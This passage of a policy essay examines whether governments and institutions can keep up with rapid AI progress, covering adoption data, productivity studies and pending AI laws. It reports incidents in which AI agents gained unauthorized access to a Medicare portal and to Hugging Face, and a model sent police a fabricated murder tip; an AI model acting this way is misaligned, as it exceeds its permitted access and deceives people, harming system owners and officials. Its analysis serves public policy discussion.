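In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total intellectual labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI does a substantial share of the research.

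To show what this would be like, they squeeze the century from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, the administration would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

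Rapid change is dangerous because not everything speeds up equally. If it did, history would turn out the same, only faster. But people still need time to think, learn and talk to each other, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. In 2020, for example, a committee of the American drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the past century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

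They claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with such a decade, not that it would be worse than slow progress. They expect progress to accelerate unevenly, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest and slow experiments holding back drug development. This weakens the comparison with 1925 a little, because a dangerous technology that needs slow experiments would also arrive later. Their forecast also depends on automated research speeding up further progress, and estimates of how strong this effect would be differ widely.

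### Amodei on Congress

Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about the next few years in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, who urgently need help, and government to Treebeard, a tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He accepts that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, because their powers are grave. But Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

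Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma, and his account of 2023 and 2024 illustrates it. Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He feared that a detailed law would burden companies and still miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would lead to better-targeted rules.

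He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules. He wants the government to require testing of the most capable models, much as it does for aircraft, and to have the power to block or reverse a release. He welcomes the steps policymakers have begun to take but worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

As head of Anthropic, Amodei has mixed incentives. Testing requirements might be easier for a large company to meet than for a small rival, but they would also let officials block his own products. His sense of urgency depends mostly on his timeline. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right that AGI is more likely to come around 2050, Congress has time for several attempts, even if it takes several years to act.

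### What does a 512-fold increase measure?

Suppose a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement, while the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. That length would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If AI could complete a 40-hour task when drafting began, it could complete a task of about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work, when the law took effect.

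The factor is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Time to write and apply the law | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 102-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 1,024-fold | 512-fold | 35-fold |

These figures measure capability, and an AI that can handle tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous. Harm also depends on who uses the AI, what it has access to, how good the defences are and how quickly people adopt it. Harm may also rise in steps. If a certain kind of attack takes 30 hours of skilled work, the doubling from 20 hours to 40 could matter more than the other eight combined.

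Some laws go out of date more slowly. A ban on breaking into other people's computers applies however capable the intruder is, but a rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation goes out of date much faster. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years a developer can build an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh as much and avoid the rule.

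### How quickly people responded in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection and disclosure can take. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder during a test on randomly chosen websites.

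| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The developer finds out | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| The developer tells the authorities | 10 September (83 days) | 7 October (81 days) |
| The public learns of it | 23 September (about 96 days) | 9 October (83 days) |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the Australian timeline, drawn largely from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had set up for tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began looking into the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, after a weekend had passed. The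 prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September (Bot Mutiny: *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations the next day (Xinhua: *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). A taskforce and a rapid review followed, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

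Philadelphia's officials moved faster once Anthropic contacted them. They met the company the next day and went public the day after that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Albanese had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

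In both cases, the AI developer was responsible for most of the delay before officials heard anything, although the second premise is usually a complaint about governments. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It told the Australian government that it had wanted to finish investigating first, and has since accepted that it should have shared early findings. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that OpenAI promised at a parliamentary hearing in October to report incidents immediately.

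Two incidents are too few to establish a typical response time. Developers found both by searching old records, which tends to turn up old events, and incidents that nobody has noticed are missing. Other responses in 2026 were quicker. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took a week to notice that one of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Others had contained the attack well before then, but Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), issued advice on 24 July, within days of the disclosure.

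The harm was also small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. In Philadelphia, an existing safeguard worked before anyone knew that an AI had sent the false tip. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips. But if either incident had caused irreversible harm, a response twelve weeks later would have come too late.

### Can AI speed up the response?

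The second premise is the weakest, because AI can help institutions as well as overtake them. Security teams can use it to find flaws before attackers do. Officials can use it to read incident reports, compare draft rules and look for loopholes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests AI forecasters, fact-checkers and negotiators that could help rivals reach agreements. Some early evidence supports using AI as a fact-checker. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

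AI could easily have removed some of the delays in the Medicare case, because software can read an inbox at any hour and wake somebody up. But it would not have made OpenAI decide to report the breach in August, so other delays would have remained.

Making laws involves the same mixture. Suppose the three years in the example above consist of one year of research and drafting, then two years of negotiation, public consultation, votes and giving companies time to comply. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the law still takes just over 25 months. In that time the capability measure grows about 79-fold, instead of 512-fold over the full three years. That is a large improvement, but further gains require people to agree to shorten the other steps.

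Institutions can sometimes respond within months when leaders see a reason to. Amodei's essay treats Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the model that made the cybersecurity risks undeniable. Within months, by June, the Trump administration had issued an executive order giving the government a larger role in AI. However, an executive order can do less than a law, and a later president can revoke it.

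Attackers can use AI without anyone's approval. A government department may have to satisfy rules on purchasing and data privacy before it can use the same tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that officials may ignore good AI advice they dislike. Officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

If better AI will help, perhaps only alignment needs work now and the other problems can wait until that AI arrives. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the rest.

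MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But they think other problems, including highly destructive weapons, damage to public reasoning and attempts to seize power, will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use AI of only intermediate ability to take control of a country. More capable AI could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would own it. They expect this danger to arise earlier than the danger of an AI takeover, since AI can seize power more easily by helping people who already have some than by acting alone.

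Other problems come later but need early work. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and major new agreements on outer space are likely by around 2027. The last major one has barely changed in almost sixty years, so the next could still apply when companies start mining asteroids. If AI systems ever deserve legal rights, the rights they get may also depend on early precedents.

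Some preparation takes a long time no matter how good the AI is. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Voters and boards choose leaders for years at a time, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen long before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove obstacles to using AI now, because getting good advice from it even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

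They also think some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make that promise. This argument works best when the race is close and both governments are cautious. American developers already lead by several months, so the United States may see less need for such a deal than China does.

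## Does AI spread slowly enough for people to adjust?

Most people feel the effects of a new AI ability after companies have turned it into a product and firms, schools and hospitals have changed how they work. Those who argue that institutions will respond too late count from when AI gains the ability. If the later steps take decades, society has far more time to adapt than one would expect from how fast AI capability grows.

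The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They don't mean that its effects will be small or easy to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the year 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

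### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a technology into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same ideas, gives an example of each and names some of the obstacles:

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
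| Product development | Companies build something people can use | An AI code editor | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use it | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and society changes around it | Software tailored to each person | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

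Most AI tests measure progress only at the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. The work that would change the profession most if AI could do it, such as preparing legal filings, is also the hardest to score, because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years. Factories ran their machines from a single steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently and give workers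 more autonomy, and they could learn how only by trying.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same trial and error with AI, because much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human in a few hours, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers could expand the driving at each stage only as far as safety allowed, and the process took over two decades. In medicine, AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

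A more capable model would not remove these limits, because they lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

### Fast progress and institutional reform

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, had changed their emphasis. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will, but they also expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning of self-improvement.

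Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask whether they have to, or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and regulators could change their procedures.

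If slow institutions give people time to adjust, as the original argument reassuringly holds, these reforms would reduce that time by making institutions faster. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can be worthwhile, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their position is strongest if reformers can speed up useful changes without also speeding up harmful ones.

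### How many firms use AI?

In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function. By this broader measure, use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the end of October 2026, according to official figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

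That is about eight percentage points a year. If that pace held, half of all businesses would use AI by around the end of 2029. Big firms are well ahead. Among those with at least 250 employees, the share was 37% in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months to May. It had reached 40.7% by early October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). An executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its questions with "Super Intelligence or SI". The new wording made little difference to the answers, and it doesn't indicate that anyone has built superintelligence.

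Other counts are much higher:

- The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026.
- In a consultancy's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of the firms used AI.

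*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains part of the difference. Ramp sees only the businesses in its own payment data, and more than a third of the consultancy's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

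Use is also shallow. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey regularly used AI, but the average was only an hour and a half a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer. But employees don't always wait for their employer to adopt AI. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work.

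Firms have predicted their own AI adoption well, which is encouraging. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate in June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it by the end of June. Six months is not much notice, but the accuracy of these predictions suggests that ordinary businesses are adopting AI roughly when they mean to.

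### Productivity and jobs

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

National statistics don't show a clear effect either. Official figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* show that American output per hour rose 2.2% in 2025, matching the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average for the current business cycle. Growth was faster late in the year, at 2.8% over the four quarters to the end of 2025, but this period is too short to attribute the faster growth to AI. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at seven large technology companies but flat across the other 493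 companies in the S&P 500. Henriques (2026), in *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*, contrasts this with the expectations of chief executives such as Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, who expects AI to spread "far faster" than electricity or the internet did.

The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although only about half as many firms used AI then. Tabarrok notes that the answers varied little with firm size.

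These results fit the "normal technology" view well, but they may reflect how little most firms have done with AI so far. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to have reduced employment. Employees' own use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to such reductions once the analysis accounted for how widely firms used AI and how much they invested in it. If the pattern holds, the effect on jobs could grow as firms move from letting staff try a chatbot to rebuilding departments around AI. The survey also ended before the strongest agents of 2026 appeared.

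### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Software is where AI has spread fastest, so it offers an early look at what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that other people's private use of AI would not blur the comparison. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

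| Output | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work of reviewing, combining and launching the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, so neither can easily replace the other. If the two had equal weight in the formula, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

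Customers add another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. Some of the missing benefit could also be in software that companies write for themselves, which the data leave out.

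*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so this was close to the best case for adoption. Output barely changed when the order came, but it rose about 12% when each developer began using AI. It kept rising as they gained experience, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. With strict controls for the calendar month, the estimated gain from AI itself was closer to 1.5-fold.

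The gains were concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. Similarly, the benefits of electrification went to factories that owners had redesigned. That took decades for the factories, compared with ten months for this company.

It also dealt with its bottleneck in a way Demirer's figures might not suggest. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the problems may take longer to appear. In either case, human review stopped slowing AI down once people no longer insisted on doing it.

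### Students, mathematicians and a broken signature scheme

Some people have adjusted to AI much faster than the averages suggest. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. These totals include students already partway through a degree, so the drop among new students was probably larger. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

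The figures don't show why students left, though journalists blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. If they are right, students responded to a change in the job market within a couple of years. That adjustment is painful for those who had already chosen the subject, and the new students may have guessed wrong about which careers are safer.

Young mathematicians have had less warning. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. The survey measured what they expected to do, and worried people may have been more likely to respond, but such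 a large shift in a couple of months is hard to reconcile with a transition that takes decades. People choosing a career have to consider the next forty years, so AI starts to affect their choices as soon as they believe it will eventually do the work.

The third case was orderly. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*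 (2026).

This was easy because the discoverers published the attack and nobody had deployed HAWK yet. If banks and browsers had already relied on it, they would have had to replace it in a huge number of devices. Criminals who found the attack first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### Can AI help with its own adoption?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the argument that advanced AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. If that is right, the forty years that electrification took are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself.

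There are early signs of this. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The share of large organisations using agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But it stayed at 22% among smaller ones, even though they presumably have simpler procedures to change. An agent that can draft an application to a drug regulator in an afternoon still can't approve it, or shorten the months for which patients must take the drug.

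AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. The Medicare breach and the false murder tip both happened during the developers' own training or test runs, before any customer had adopted anything. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see benefits and risks as arising "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", could answer that an agent with internet access is already deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. But then only a few decisions inside one company stand between capability and harm, instead of a long series of steps with many chances to intervene.

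### When one user is enough

Average adoption is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because a single attacker can do harm with AI before most businesses have adopted it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar argument against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, accepting that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but arguing that they understate its impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor think trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is hopeless, because the model often can't tell what its work is for. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and, for biological weapons, in controls on buying dangerous materials. They also think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find the flaws in their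 own systems first.

HAWK supports them on that last point. But defence works only if many organisations adopt it, because an attacker needs only one weak target. Slow diffusion gives employees time to retrain, but it also leaves hospitals and small firms with old defences against new attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage defenders to adopt AI sooner. They also acknowledge a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in protection against pandemics, so some of the defences they rely on are not yet in place.

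### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Resilience means being able to absorb a shock and carry on. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* takes electricity as its model, since people made it safe enough for a child to use by adding one layer of protection after another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting what democracy depends on, such as a free press and fair labour markets
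- building the ability to respond, through research on risks, technical experts in government and openness from developers
- preparing directly, with early-warning systems, incident reports and defences against known dangers
- spreading AI widely, including by publishing models for anyone to use, so that no company or government controls it

They expect the first three to help whatever happens. The fourth, they admit, is a gamble because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

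In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using "adaptation buffers" to time these preparations. When an AI first gains a dangerous ability, only a few rich companies can build such a model, but the cost then falls until many people can. The buffer is the time in between, when society can strengthen its defences. Toner prefers this approach to trying to permanently stop the ability from spreading, which would take very intrusive controls.

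Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. A group with $1 million to spend would have to wait just over four years if the cost falls threefold a year, or two years if it falls tenfold. The wait could be shorter if somebody steals the model or another developer publishes a similar one. Several Chinese developers publish their models, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than a year behind American ones, so one year may be a more realistic estimate of the wait than four.

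To use a buffer well, developers would have to test for dangerous abilities and tell defenders as soon as they found one. Software companies could then fix flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on orders. A year is enough for many such repairs but too short to replace the cryptography banks use or build new vaccine factories, so that work has to begin before any AI has the abilities it is meant to defend against.

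## Can law and regulators keep up?

Three American states and the European Union have already passed laws that cover the most capable AI models. The quickest, California's SB 53, took effect a year after it was introduced. The slowest, the EU's AI Act, was proposed in April 2021, and some of its important duties won't start until August 2028.

| Law | Introduced | Passed | Takes effect | What it requires | Delay or weakening |
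|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | None so far |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025, signed that December | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Before signing, the governor negotiated the top fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million |
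| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Signed July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | None so far |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Spring 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | Bans on some uses, checks on high-risk systems, testing of the most capable models | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months |

The one-year figure for California leaves out a failed first attempt. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, introduced a tougher bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Wiener expanded SB 53 into a broad transparency bill only in July 2025. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the additions drew on recommendations from experts the governor had convened. The legislature passed the bill two months later. Agreeing on what a law should do took much longer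 than writing it.

The state laws also require fairly little. California and New York make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but neither state's law lets a regulator block a model. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the states cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $1 million in revenue about every five minutes.

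### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU's rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026. The postponement took effect three days later, six days before the original deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

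One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. The standards still weren't ready after the EU had spent three years passing the Act and two more preparing to apply this part of it.

But the high-risk rules have little to do with superintelligence. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include testing the most capable ones and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025. The EU's AI Office could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, and the May agreement on the postponement did not change that date, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Fines under these rules can reach 3% of a company's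 worldwide turnover, which for a leading developer is far more than any American state can impose.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of early December, the three main proposals would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

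| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approve each advanced model before release | Set safety standards, block models that fail and limit how fast capabilities grow |

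The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because an automated researcher could do most of its work before anyone outside the company had access to it. The Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might cover something like Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

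The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Even if the president signed it on the first day of the new Congress, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

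The July version of the FRONTIER Act was faster, giving the regulator 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). On the same optimistic assumption, those rules would be ready in July 2027.

The table sets these dates beside some of the earlier forecasts.

| Date | What begins | Forecast for around that time |
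|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws | Superhuman AI researcher: median of February 2027 in the AI Futures Model, after its update for METR's findings |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | Top-expert-dominating AI: 35–65% chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| During 2028 | Independent audits in Illinois | Automated AI researcher: OpenAI's target is March 2028 |
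| July 2028 at the earliest | Most of the SAFE AI Act | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo, in August 2026) |

If the early forecasts are right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive while the only rules in force are state disclosure laws, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and whatever powers governments already have.

### Should federal law override the states?

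In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, developers would have faced audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum daily fine for one violation would have been well under 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a day.

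Supporters of overriding state laws say companies need one set of rules rather than different rules in each state. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override the states. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

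In the autumn, a Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would again have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026). Two days after Stan's report, a coalition letter urged senators to set a minimum standard that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "remarkable".

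Companies may now have to comply with several overlapping state laws. These laws are very similar so far, so the extra burden is probably modest. They are also the only binding rules the United States has for frontier developers. The complaint that state laws create a patchwork will become stronger if more states legislate and their requirements start to conflict.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June Amodei called for a federal power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which safety advocates thought fell well short of his proposal. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic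 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also worries that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

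There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since officials could otherwise block a model to punish a company they dislike. But evidence of an *imminent* catastrophe may not exist until it is too late to prevent one. A court could instead review a temporary order soon after the government issues it, which would protect companies without making officials wait.

### How fast governments have moved before

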